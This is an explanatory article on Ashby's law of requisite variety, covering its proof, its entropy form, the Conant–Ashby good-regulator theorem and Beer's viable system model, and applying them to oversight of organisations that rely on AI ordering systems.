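# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the control of AI-dependent systems

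## What are variety, regulation and resilience engineering?

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping something within acceptable limits while events disturb it. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) published it in 1956. It states that a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances it meets. Ashby proved this using a table of moves and outcomes. Safety researchers later adopted the law, and it is directly relevant to organisations that now leave many of their decisions to AI systems.

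### Ashby and cybernetics

Ashby took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and then worked in mental hospitals for most of three decades, much of that time in the laboratory. The theory began as a hobby. In May 1928, while still a medical student, he started a journal of ideas about the brain, which eventually ran to 7,189 pages in 25 volumes (Haug, 2016, *The Thinking Machine*). In *Biography*, his daughter Jill describes the journal as a retreat unrelated to his daily work. But in January 1938 the superintendent of St Andrew's Hospital in Northampton, where Ashby was pathologist, bacteriologist and biochemist, wrote in the annual report that Dr Ashby had begun to study "the theory of organization as applied to the nervous system".

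Ten years later, Ashby and his assistant Denis Bannister had built the homeostat, partly from surplus bomb-control units. It consisted of four linked boxes, each with a metal vane dipping into a trough of water. A vane that stood off-centre sent current to the other boxes and moved their vanes, so a push on one set all four swinging. As long as a box remained off balance, it stepped through a table of random settings for its own feedback, and it stopped when a setting brought the vane to rest. The machine needed no information about what had pushed it. Ashby thought that brains learn in much the same way, and newspapers called the homeostat a robot brain. The scientists who saw him present it at a 1952 conference in New York doubted that random switching could explain anything as intricate as learning.

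By then this kind of work was called cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Ashby (1956) starts from that definition in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He explains that a cybernetician asks what a thing does and largely ignores what it is made of. The cybernetician also asks what else the thing might do, whereas an older kind of scientist would ask only what it did. Ashby's example is a fertilised egg that grows into a rabbit. Physiologists had wanted to know why it grows at all, and they found the answer in its supply of energy. The cybernetician takes the energy for granted and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit rather than a dog or a fish.

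Ashby was a psychiatrist, and he explains in the preface that he wanted a general theory to find out what principles a doctor must follow to restore normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity". For two centuries, he argued, scientists had mostly studied simple systems or ones they could break into simple parts, and for a century they had accepted the rule of changing one factor at a time. That method often fails in a brain or an economy, because changing one factor immediately changes others, perhaps a great many. Barnwood House in Gloucester, where he was working when he wrote the book, had been the first hospital in Britain to use electroconvulsive therapy, in 1939, and leucotomy, the surgical cutting of connections in the frontal lobes, in 1941. The effects of both treatments on the rest of the patient were hard to trace. Ashby also wanted one vocabulary for all such systems.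 Engineers described an automatic pilot in engineering terms, and anatomists described the part of the brain that steadies movement in anatomical terms, so neither group could easily see that they were studying similar problems.

Jill finds the need for variety in Ashby's journal in October 1952 and a proof of the law by February 1953. Ashby decided to write the *Introduction* on Christmas Eve 1952, at his father's suggestion. He said that the book laid a foundation on which others might build methods of treating patients, and that his belief in such treatments was a matter of faith.

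### Regulation in a water bath

Laboratories often keep samples warm in a water bath, a tank with a thermostat that switches a heater on and off. Suppose the water has to stay between 36 and 37 °C, a range Ashby uses for a thermostat. Nearly all the terms of the theory apply to this tank.

A disturbance is an event that would push an outcome out of its acceptable range if nothing were done. Examples are a cold flask lowered into the water, a draught from an open door, and sunlight warming the tank. A regulator is whatever chooses responses to disturbances so that outcomes stay acceptable. Here it is the thermostat, but it could also be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The thermostat has two possible responses, heater on and heater off. The outcome is the temperature that results from the disturbance and the response together, given facts the thermostat cannot alter, such as the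 size of the tank and the thickness of its walls.

Temperature is also the bath's essential variable. Essential variables are the outcomes that must stay within set limits for a system to survive or do its job. Ashby took the idea from physiology. A mouse running from a cat can crouch, turn its head or lose an ear and still be a living mouse, but not if it ends up in four pieces. The mouse survives as long as it stays within the set of living states, which a biologist can usually describe by limits on a few quantities. Ashby applied the same scheme to an industrial plant that has to run satisfactorily. Someone must specify the limits before anyone can judge whether the regulation is good or bad.

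A good regulator, in Ashby's phrase, "blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to essential variables". He imagines a buyer who tests two baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The first record wanders up and down, and from it the buyer could work out when the cold and the heat arrived. The second bath is better because its record is nearly flat, so the buyer can't tell from it what happened that day. Similarly, if a person in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is a poor one.

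Disturbances can be blocked in two broad ways, passively and actively. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of bites and knocks without having to distinguish between them. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent, work out what is coming and parry it. Thick insulation around the tank is passive like the shell, while the thermostat is closer to the fencer. But the thermostat gets no information about a cold flask until the water has begun to cool, so the temperature always drifts a little before the heater comes on. It can respond only once the damage has begun, unlike a mouse that runs when it sees a cat. Ashby counts both kinds of response as regulation. His law chiefly concerns active regulation, in which the regulator must have a suitable response ready.

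### Counting variety

Ashby used variety to compare disturbances with responses. The variety of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it. A row of twelve letters that contains only a's, b's and c's has a variety of three.

It is often handier to give the logarithm of that number to base 2, in which case the unit is the bit. A bit is the variety in one yes-or-no answer. With eight possible states, one well-chosen question leaves four, a second leaves two and a third leaves one, so eight states are 3 bits:

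log₂ 8 = 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A pack of 52 cards has a variety of about 5.7 bits. Measuring variety in logarithms turns multiplication into addition. In Ashby's example, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish their sex but not their breed. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1, so together they distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen kinds of chick.

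The variety of a set depends on the observer. A semaphore signaller has two arms and can hold each in any of eight positions, which makes 64 combinations. A distant observer cannot tell the left arm from the right, so "one up, one down" looks the same whichever arm is up. Eight of the 64 combinations have both arms in the same position, and the other 56 form 28 pairs that look alike, so the distant observer can distinguish 36 signals. Ashby concludes that variety is not an intrinsic property of a set, and that stating it may require specifying what the observer can tell apart.

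Variety depends on the observer's purpose as much as on what the observer can distinguish. A laboratory manager taking inventory might list eight kinds of flask that people put into the bath, which gives a variety of 3 bits. For keeping the water warm, all eight may count as a single disturbance, because the same response, more heat, deals with each. This is partly why a thermostat with two responses can regulate a room where many different things happen. It also works because it can switch repeatedly. Ten successive settings of on or off allow 1,024 patterns of heating, or 10 bits. A claim that a regulator has too little variety for its task therefore depends on which differences are counted and over what period.

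### Who sets the target

Ashby distinguishes the controller, who sets the target, from the regulator, whose job is to reach it despite disturbances. When a technician sets the bath to 37 °C one week and 25 °C the next, she is the controller and the thermostat is the regulator.

Ashby concludes that perfect regulation makes complete control possible. If the regulator were perfect, the controller could have any outcome she liked by naming it, without knowing anything about flasks, draughts or sunlight. She loses that control when the regulator runs out of responses. If strong sun drives the water past 37 °C when the heater is already off, the thermostat can do nothing more because it has no cooling to switch on. The water will keep warming whatever temperature the technician sets on the dial.

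Ashby does not discuss where targets come from in his book and assumes that someone has already set them. Setting a target is easy for a water bath. In an organisation, the same person often sets the target, as controller, and acts to meet it, as regulator. For example, the ward manager who decides how long a patient may reasonably wait is often also the person who phones round for extra staff when the ward fills up.

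### Resilience engineering and Safety-II

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety research that studies how systems adapt to expected and unexpected conditions. Its first symposium met in 2004. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, trace the field partly to dissatisfaction with accident models that run in a straight line from cause to effect. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, calls a system resilient if it can keep performing as required by adjusting what it does before, during or after a disturbance. He calls the matching view of safety Safety-II, which treats safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Most people instead think of safety as the absence of accidents, which Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, label Safety-I. On that view, people look like a hazard because they are the most variable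 part of the system. Supporters of Safety-II hold that work usually goes right because people keep adjusting it to circumstances that procedures don't fully cover. In Ashby's vocabulary, those adjustments are responses, and a rule that forbids them reduces the regulator's variety. Safety-II also has critics. Herrera and colleagues report the objection that nobody can study what goes well without also understanding what goes wrong, and *Safety III* (2026) classes Safety-II as the opposite of the systems-engineering approach to safety.

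### AI-dependent systems

An AI-dependent system is an organisation whose essential variables depend on decisions made by AI systems. A firm that uses AI only to edit its newsletter does not qualify, because a bad newsletter would barely affect the firm.

Suppose a supermarket chain has 400 shops, and each night an AI system decides how much of each of 1,000 fresh products to send to each shop. That makes 400,000 decisions a night. The chain's essential variables include how often customers find an empty shelf, how much food the shops throw away and whether the company has cash to pay its suppliers. Disturbances occur daily, such as a heatwave that makes salad sell out or a lorry breaking down on the motorway. The directors are controllers when they decide how much waste to accept. The AI system does most of the regulating, with help from shop managers who know their own customers.

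The AI system can also cause disturbances. Suppose one shop sells unusually many lilies for a large funeral, and the system mistakes the sale for a trend and sends crates of lilies for the next fortnight. A manager who spots the first delivery has time to cancel the rest. It is much less clear who would catch a few thousand mistakes of different kinds scattered among 400,000 orders on the same night. Staff at head office might, if they had enough responses and could choose among them fast enough. The directors might instead restrict what the AI system may order, so that fewer kinds of mistake can occur, or buy a second AI system to check the first.

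Ashby's law applies to each of these arrangements, because someone or something has to supply the responses an organisation needs. Who or what can do that as organisations hand more of their decisions to AI systems?

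## What exactly does the law of requisite variety prove?

The law is a fact about rectangular tables. To derive it, Ashby asks his readers to forget about regulation for a few pages and watch two players, D and R, at a game. Both of them can see this table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

D moves first and picks a row. R sees which row it is and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. With this table R can always win, by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α, and row 3 with γ. R could also force a *b* every time, or a *c*, and so has complete control of the outcome.

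Most tables give R less control. Ashby's next one has five rows and four columns. Every row contains an *a*, so R can always score *a*. But two rows have no *b*, so R can't always score *b*, and *c* doesn't occur at all. A player told to score *c* would lose every round, and extra columns would help only if they contained *c*.

That table makes it easy to get an *a*, however. Its third column reads *a, a, a, a, b* from top to bottom, so R can pick that column every time without looking at D's move, as long as D avoids the last row. To rule out such games, Ashby considers only tables in which no outcome occurs twice in the same column. R then has to watch D, because whenever D changes rows, R must change columns or accept a different outcome.

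### Counting the outcomes

Ashby's example of a table without repeats has nine rows and three columns. This one is the same size:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | d | g | k |
| **2** | k | d | g |
| **3** | g | k | d |
| **4** | b | b | b |
| **5** | q | c | q |
| **6** | m | n | p |
| **7** | n | p | m |
| **8** | s | t | n |
| **9** | h | j | s |

Before play starts, R has to choose one reply to each row. Suppose R no longer cares which letters come up and only wants as few different ones as possible. In row 1, R can get *k* by choosing γ. Each column contains only one *k*, so R has to switch to α to get *k* in row 2 and to β to get it in row 3. Row 4 has no *k*, because those in all three columns are in earlier rows, so R has to accept a second letter.

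The same reasoning works for any table without repeats. If there are *c* columns, a given letter occurs at most *c* times in the whole table, so it can serve for at most *c* rows. If R's replies produce *n* different letters, those letters cover at most *n × c* rows between them. They have to cover all *r* rows, so *n × c* is at least *r*, and therefore

n ≥ r/c.

That is the whole proof. With nine rows and three columns, R can't get below three letters. In this table the best R can manage is five, because row 4 offers only *b*, row 5 offers only *c* or *q*, and none of these letters occurs in any other row. So r/c is a lower bound, and whether a player can reach it depends on how the letters are arranged.

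For regulation, the rows are disturbances, the columns are responses and the letters are outcomes. Suppose there are 64 disturbances and 8 responses. Then at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes will occur, however well the regulator chooses. In bits the division becomes a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

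Here V(D) is 6 bits and V(R) is 3 bits, so at least 3 bits of variety get through to the outcome.

A simple number game reaches this floor exactly. D picks a number from 0 to 63, and R subtracts a number from 0 to 7. If R always subtracts the remainder when D's number is divided by 8, the result is one of the eight multiples of 8 from 0 to 56, and no rule can produce fewer outcomes. With 16 responses the floor would drop to four outcomes, and with 32 to two, so each doubling of the responses lowers it by one bit. In this game, Ashby's often-repeated phrase "only variety can destroy variety" means that R would need all 64 subtractions to get the same result every time.

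Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". Like the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't, it can't be overturned by inventing a better circuit. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" for the same reason. An engineer who wants to lower the minimum variety in outcomes has to change the table of disturbances and responses, either by adding responses or by altering what the disturbances lead to.

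### Why the slogan is too strong

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a cautious popular version of the law, that the more actions a control system has available, the more perturbations it can compensate for. Other writers turn this into a threshold and require a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) presents roughly this version to engineers of AI systems, stating that for one system to be a stable regulator of another, its output must have at least as much variety as the other system's input. The formula printed beside this sentence is weaker. It gives the least possible variety of outcomes as V(D) − V(R), or zero if that number is negative. A regulator that falls short of the threshold can therefore still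 regulate a great deal, but it can't hold the outcome to a single value, and even that limit applies only in tables without repeats.

One of Ashby's exercises is a counterexample to the threshold. A butler is expecting a dinner guest but doesn't know which of three people it will be. Mr A will accept only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only sherry, brandy or red wine. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve sherry to either of the men and gin to Mrs B. He needs only two bottles for three possible disturbances because the sherry column contains the same good outcome twice. The whisky adds to the variety of his cellar but doesn't help him, since none of the guests will accept it.

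The threshold also doesn't apply if several outcomes are acceptable. Ashby mentions a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in brightness and distance. The photographer needs at least twenty camera settings to make every negative equally dense and sharp. A photographer who only wants recognisable faces can manage with far fewer. Likewise, a regulator with 8 responses to 64 disturbances can't reduce the number of outcomes below eight, but this does no harm if all eight are acceptable.

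They do have to be the right eight. In the number game, suppose the acceptable results are 0 to 7. R can subtract at most 7, so R succeeds when D calls 14 or lower and fails on the other 49 numbers. There are as many acceptable results and responses as before, but the acceptable results now lie next to each other, and R's small subtractions can't bring the large numbers down to them.

Ashby himself corrected for a further case, in which the surroundings absorb some of the disturbances before the regulator does anything. Suppose the laboratory's water bath has such thick walls that the disturbances fall into groups of four, and all four in a group leave the water at the same temperature if the heater stays as it is. In the table, each outcome then occurs four times in a column. Call this number *k*. One outcome can now serve for *k × c* rows where before it could serve for only *c*, and the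 law becomes

V(O) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R).

With 64 disturbances, 8 responses and *k* = 4, the floor is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. Without the thick walls it was 3 bits. Reducing the outcomes to one would take 16 responses, a quarter of the 64 implied by the slogan. A tortoise inside its shell is close to the extreme case, in which *k* equals the number of disturbances and the animal needs no response. Ashby remarks that this passive blocking is occasionally enough for survival, but that more often the regulator has to act as well.

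Given this correction, judging whether an overseer has enough variety requires four numbers: how many things can go wrong, how many actions the overseer can take, how many outcomes are tolerable, and how many of the disturbances would lead to the same outcome if nobody intervened. The last two are usually harder to find out.

### How much fits into the table

Each round of Ashby's game has only one row and one column, but the game can still represent complex regulation because a row can stand for a whole situation. For example, a railway signalman may have several trains coming into his section at once, though he could easily handle any one of them by itself. Ashby treats the whole pattern of arriving trains as a single disturbance, and the whole pattern of signals and points that the signalman sets as a single response. The acceptable outcomes include "no collision" and probably some others.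 Treating whole patterns as rows makes the table much longer. If each of five trains can be early, on time or late, the table has 3⁵ = 243 rows.

The same method works when the table seems unreliable. Suppose a heater's output varies slightly with the mains voltage, so the same disturbance and response don't always produce the same temperature. Ashby gives each combination of flask and voltage its own row, as a separate disturbance, which makes the outcomes definite again. He warns that redescribing the fluctuation doesn't remove it. The regulator now faces more rows and needs a more complicated rule.

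Regulation can involve movement, even though Ashby treats every target as some quantity to hold constant. A searchlight that follows an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles to keep the angle between the beam and the aircraft at zero. Similarly, a supermarket's deliveries may rise and fall all week to keep the gap between stock and demand small.

### The law in terms of entropy

Counting rows gives a disturbance that happens every day the same weight as one that happens once a century. Ashby therefore proved the law again with entropy, a measure from the work of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in the 1940s. The entropy of a source is the average uncertainty, in bits, about what it will produce next:

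H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where *p* is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. Four equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 2 bits, the same as their variety. If they occur in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1, as in an example Ashby takes from Shannon, the entropy is only 1.75 bits, because someone who always bets on the commonest one will be right half the time.

The proof takes a few lines. Let E be the outcome, and write H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who already knows the disturbance. One can work out the joint uncertainty about disturbance and response by starting from either of them, so

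H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

In place of the rule against repeats in a column, Ashby now assumes that for a given response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only increase the right-hand side, which gives

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).

The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty about response and outcome. That can never exceed the two separate uncertainties added together, H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

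H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome, which the regulator is meant to reduce. H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbances. H(R) measures how varied the responses are in use, and this variety helps the regulator. H(R|D) is the part of that variety that does not depend on the disturbance, such as whim, error or random switching, and it reduces the benefit.

With 64 equally likely disturbances again, and a regulator that uses its 8 responses equally often, the floor is 6 + H(R|D) − 3 bits. If each disturbance always gets the same response, H(R|D) is zero and the floor is 3 bits, as before. If the regulator picks among all 8 responses at random, H(R|D) is 3 bits and the floor goes back up to 6 bits, so the regulator achieves nothing. If it can sort the disturbances only into four equal groups, and tosses a coin to choose between two responses reserved for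 each group, H(R|D) is 1 bit and the floor is 4 bits.

The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, which is the number of bits an observer could learn about the disturbance by watching the response. A long list of available responses therefore helps only to the extent that the regulator varies its responses with the disturbance.

### The regulator as a channel

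A regulator is therefore a kind of communication channel, because information about a disturbance has to travel through it to the place where a response can cancel the effect. In Ashby's restatement of the law, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He adds that this explains why animals with a great deal to lose have sensitive skins and inquisitive habits, which might otherwise look like an evolutionary mistake because they bring in extra variety. An animal can keep a danger away from its essential variables only if information about the danger reaches its nervous system.

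Shannon had proved a similar result about telephone and telegraph lines, as Theorem 10 of his theory. If noise has corrupted a message, a second line can carry corrections, but they can't remove more noise than the amount of information that line carries. In Ashby's version, the noise is the disturbance and the correction line is the regulator. The message that has to arrive is the same value repeated, so its entropy is zero. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, Ashby (1991) recalls that he recognised the law's relation to Shannon's theorem only after he had formulated the law.

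Channel capacity is the greatest rate at which a person, device or organisation can take in or pass on information, in bits per unit of time. In Ashby's example of a ship, the telegraph from the bridge to the engine room can transmit one of nine speeds every five seconds, or about 0.63 bits a second. The wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, or 5.64 bits a second, which brings the total to about 6.3. Sailors know from experience that these two controls are normally enough, so Ashby infers from the law that the gusts, shoals and traffic that threaten a ship do not normally amount to more than about 6.3 bits a second.

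His general is worse off. The enemy has ten divisions, and each can manoeuvre with a variety of 10⁶ bits a day, so together they produce 10⁷, or ten million. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers. Each of them sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits per letter:

10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day.

In the answers at the back of the book, Ashby calls this "grossly insufficient", since at most one-seventeenth of the enemy's variety can reach the general. It would take 174 signallers to carry all of it. Even if the general knew everything, he could dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day. That is 360,000 bits a day, even less than the information that reaches him, so hiring more signallers would not help. Ashby then considered what a regulator in this position could do.

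The exercise asks about *complete* regulation, which makes the general's position look more desperate than it may be. It takes ten million bits to distinguish every manoeuvre, but many manoeuvres will call for the same reply, just as Mr A and Mr C both call for sherry, and a general can usually accept more than one outcome. How many of the ten million bits he can ignore depends on the war and can't be determined from the arithmetic.

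A small error rate reduces the capacity by a larger proportion. Ashby borrows another example from Shannon, a line that carries equal numbers of 0s and 1s and gets ten in every thousand wrong. The line loses 0.081 bits per symbol, or about eight per cent of the information, because the receiver doesn't know which ten symbols are wrong. The error rate understates the loss because guesses can be right by chance. If somebody cut the wire and the receiver tossed a coin for each symbol, he would get about half of them right and learn nothing. If one per cent of the general's signals were wrong in the same way, his 576,000 bits would shrink to about 529,000.

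### Must a good regulator be a model?

Ashby later made a bolder claim with Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois. People who build a regulator for something complicated, such as the traffic around an airport, often start by making a model of it. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argued that they have to. Conant and Ashby thought the result would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis. By their reasoning, a brain that keeps its owner alive efficiently would have to learn by forming models of its surroundings.

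In their proof, Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as small as it can be. They describe a regulator by the probability that it gives each response to each event in the system. Suppose a regulator responds to one event sometimes in a way that leads to outcome X and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome Y, and that over all events X occurs 60 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent. If the regulator gives the X response to that event a little more often, so that the overall split becomes 70 to 30, the entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.88, so the original regulator was not the best possible. In the best possible regulator, all the responses that ever follow a given event must lead to the same outcome, so the designer loses nothing by keeping one of them and dropping the rest. This leaves a fixed rule with one response for each event, and Conant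 and Ashby call the regulator that follows this rule a model of the system.

Critics have objected that this is much less than the title claims, and on the proof as it stands they are right. A rule that assigns a response to each event need not represent the events in any ordinary sense. The butler's rule is sherry for Mr A, gin for Mrs B and sherry for Mr C, so someone who knew only that he had opened the sherry could not tell which of the two men had come. Conant and Ashby's abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic with the system being regulated", which suggests a one-to-one match, but their proof allows a rule that gives the same response to any number of events. They list half a dozen meanings of "isomorphism" and concede that with so many to choose from one might "make practically any assertion one likes" and adjust the definitions until it was true.

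Their measure of success is also a problem. They first define success sensibly, as reaching one of a set of good outcomes, such as a hunter's shot hitting the pheasant. In the proof they replace this with low entropy, which requires only that the outcomes be alike. A butler who poured whisky for everyone would disappoint all three of his possible guests. But because the outcome would always be the same, its entropy would be zero, so he would count as an optimal regulator and as a model of his guests.

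A smaller and more useful result survives these objections. If a regulator can tell which event has occurred, it gains nothing by choosing its responses at random, so a designer need only consider rules that assign one response to each event. Conant and Ashby add that if the probabilities of the events change slowly, the best rule will change with them. But the proof allows any rule for matching responses to events, which assumes that the regulator can tell the events apart. It doesn't cover a regulator that observes them imperfectly.

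### What looking adds

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000) dealt with dim sight in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compared a controller that acts blind with one that first observes the system, and asked how much more uncertainty the observer can remove. Their answer was that it can remove at most the amount that blind action could remove, plus the information the controller has gathered:

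ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(blind, at best) + I.

ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, and I is the mutual information between the state of the system and the controller's action.

For example, suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to be heads or tails, and a player who wants heads may turn it over or leave it alone. If the player chooses without looking, the odds stay even and the uncertainty remains 1 bit. A player who peeks first gets one bit of information and can guarantee heads by turning the coin if necessary. If the light is poor and the peek is right only nine times out of ten, it supplies 0.53 bits. The player then ends up with heads nine times out of ten, and the uncertainty about the coin falls by the same 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47.

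If the player may also shake the table until the coin falls into a slot that holds it heads up, the player doesn't need to look. The term for blind action covers this case, and its role is much the same as that of Ashby's log *k*. Both terms represent the regulation that is possible without information. To achieve any more, the regulator has to find out what is happening.

### What else a regulator needs

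The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for regulation. A regulator with too few responses will fail to hold the outcome steady, but one with enough may also fail. In the first game, with three rows and three columns, R has 27 possible rules, and exactly one of them produces an *a* every time. Suppose R answers row 1 with α, row 2 with β and row 3 with γ. R is using a different move for each row, and the entropy bound is zero, so the law allows perfect regulation. But the outcomes are *b*, *c* and *a*, which vary as much as if R had stayed on one column. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses there are 8⁶⁴ possible rules, a number with 58 digits, and the law doesn't show how to find a good one.

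The game is also unrealistic in that D moves and then waits while R studies the table. Real disturbances take effect while the regulator is still working out what they are. The thermostat in the water bath always lags in this way, and Conant and Ashby describe a centre in a cow's brain that lags too, raising heat production only once the blood has cooled. But if someone drives a stream of ice-cold air past the animal, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising with no fall beforehand, because the skin has sensed the cold and the nervous system has acted before the blood could change. Conant had shown that only this second kind of regulation, which works from the cause of the disturbance rather than waiting for an error, can in principle be perfect.

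Ashby's table can account for time if the target includes a time limit. He suggests a thermostat that must keep water within its usual range and, if something pushes the water ten degrees outside that range, bring it back within a minute. A response that takes two minutes then leads to an unacceptable outcome. A count of the regulator's responses should therefore leave out any that would take effect too late, which may shorten the list considerably.

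Accurate communication can also take time. Shannon proved that people can send messages over an unreliable line with as few errors as they please, but Ashby notes that they must either wait while enough symbols accumulate for the code to work or use more capacity than the minimum. Delays can also occur when the total daily capacity is sufficient. The 174 signallers who could in theory carry all of the general's intelligence work only eight hours a day. If an enemy division sets off an hour after they stop, they can't report it for another fifteen hours.

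## Does the law hold for organisations and governments?

Ashby thought the law held for organisations and governments. Soon after proving it, he asked how much a dictator can control a country. He argued that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more" as far as regulation went. He added that only the future could test this statement, and that its chief virtue meanwhile was to be "exact and uncompromising".

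Measuring control in man-power is less exact than it sounds, because a man-power is not a unit of variety. One way to estimate the limit in bits is to use Ashby's example of a general who can dictate 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Germany had about 80 million inhabitants in 1939, so a dictator working at that rate could make one yes-or-no decision about each of them every 222 days, if he did nothing else. He could hardly have regulated their bread supply that way. But he could still do enormous harm, because the law limits how well one person can fit responses to circumstances, and doing harm does not require a good fit. An order to invade Poland contains very few bits, and more than a million soldiers carried it out.

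A historian testing Ashby's claim would first have to choose Germany's essential variables, such as the coal in its power stations, and the limits for each. She would need a list of the disturbances that threatened them, with their frequencies, and some idea of how many would have ended the same way if nobody in Berlin had acted. The hardest task would be separating Hitler's responses from everyone else's. If an official drafted a decree and Hitler signed it unread, the official supplied the variety. She would need many similar situations to estimate the mutual information between the disturbances and the choices Hitler made himself, but the war is a single case.

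The claim also treats Hitler only as a regulator. If he set targets and thousands of officials worked out how to meet them, he was a controller in Ashby's sense, and a controller with a good regulator can achieve far more than one man-power.

### Beer's variety engineering

Company directors depend on subordinates in the same way. Stafford Beer, a British specialist in operational research (the mathematical study of how organisations run), applied Ashby's law to management, chiefly in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). A manager has far fewer responses than the business has states. Beer wanted managers to close this gap deliberately, from both sides. An attenuator, such as a weekly summary or a shorter list of products, reduces the variety that reaches the manager. An amplifier, such as a standing instruction or a trained deputy, extends what the manager can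 do. Beer thought the two sides would come into balance even if nobody planned it. For example, a manager who never decides which letters to answer will still leave most of them unanswered.

Suppose the same supermarket chain has no AI system, and each of its 400 shops has 20 problems a day that somebody must deal with, such as a broken freezer, a sick cashier or a late lorry. That makes 8,000 problems a day, and the operations director can think properly about 40. The shop managers settle 19 out of every 20 themselves, which leaves 400. Twenty area managers receive 20 each and settle 18, which leaves 40 for the director. She then notices that ten of the 40 are requests for permission to call a repairman. She lets every shop spend up to £500 on repairs without asking, which gives all 400 shops a response they can use for years to come.

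Beer generalised this arrangement into the viable system model, a scheme of five functions that he thought any organisation needs to survive. *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) describes them. System 1 is the management of the basic units, here the shops, which run the daily business with wide autonomy. System 2 stops the units from getting in each other's way, for example with a timetable for the lorries. System 3 manages the whole chain in the present. It divides up the money and overrides a unit only when the chain's cohesion is at risk. Because reports from the shops may be wrong or flattering, System 3 also has an auditing channel, System 3*, through which managers inspect the shops themselves. System 4 watches the outside world and the future, and System 5 settles what the organisation is for and resolves conflicts between present and future needs. Each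 unit has the same five functions within it, so a shop also needs somebody who thinks about next year.

Such a scheme relies heavily on filters. De Raadt's *Cybernetic Filters and Management Information Systems* proposed building them into office computers, which at the time overloaded managers with "customary heaps of computer printouts". A good filter would block the noise and send each disturbance to the level best able to handle it.

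But filtering reports doesn't change the disturbances themselves. If a freezer fails and the director never hears of it, the food still thaws unless somebody in the shop acts. Filtering is harmless when a person lower down has the right response, or when the differences it removes wouldn't have changed what anyone did. Suppose one customer in each of the 400 shops returns a bag of salad and complains that it made her ill. Each manager apologises, gives a refund and considers the matter settled, so none of the complaints reaches the director, although all 400 bags came from the same field. Beer did provide for alarms that climb the hierarchy when a unit's performance departs significantly from normal, but one refund is normal for any shop and wouldn't trigger an alarm.

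### What survives the objections

Dewhurst denies that requisite variety is a generally applicable law, accepting it only as one strategy among others for certain control situations. In Dewhurst's view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may miss options when designing a controller.

Ashby's law is a theorem that, in his words, "owes nothing to experiment". No phenomenon can contradict it, but for the same reason it can't be used to determine whether a particular ministry resembles his table. Ashby could consistently say that we need to test the claim that Germany was a table without repeats, in which one man chose the columns, but not the law itself. Dewhurst's warning about missed options also seems right. A manager who has learned that only variety can destroy variety will probably ask for more staff. She may not think of buying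 freezers that break down less often, the equivalent of thickening the walls of the water bath.

A second objection is that nobody can count the variety of a society. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, imagines a country where each citizen is either rich or poor and either a communist or a capitalist, so one citizen has four possible states. Berrisford asks what the figure would be for a million citizens, and concludes that the variety of a large business, with its thousands of variables, is incalculable and "well-nigh infinite".

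The number of bits needed to describe the imaginary country's million people depends on what an official wants to know. Tracking every citizen by name takes 2 bits each, or 2 million bits in all. Knowing only how many people fall into each of the four groups takes about 57 bits, and knowing whether most citizens are rich takes 1 bit. The choice of categories can therefore change the answer by a factor of two million, which makes it a bigger obstacle than the size of the society.

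Ashby's answer was that an investigator should study only the facts relevant to "some main interest that is already given". This works for a company that wants its freezers to stay below −18 °C. In a country, people disagree about the main interest, and two ministers with different aims will arrive at different figures even if neither makes a mistake.

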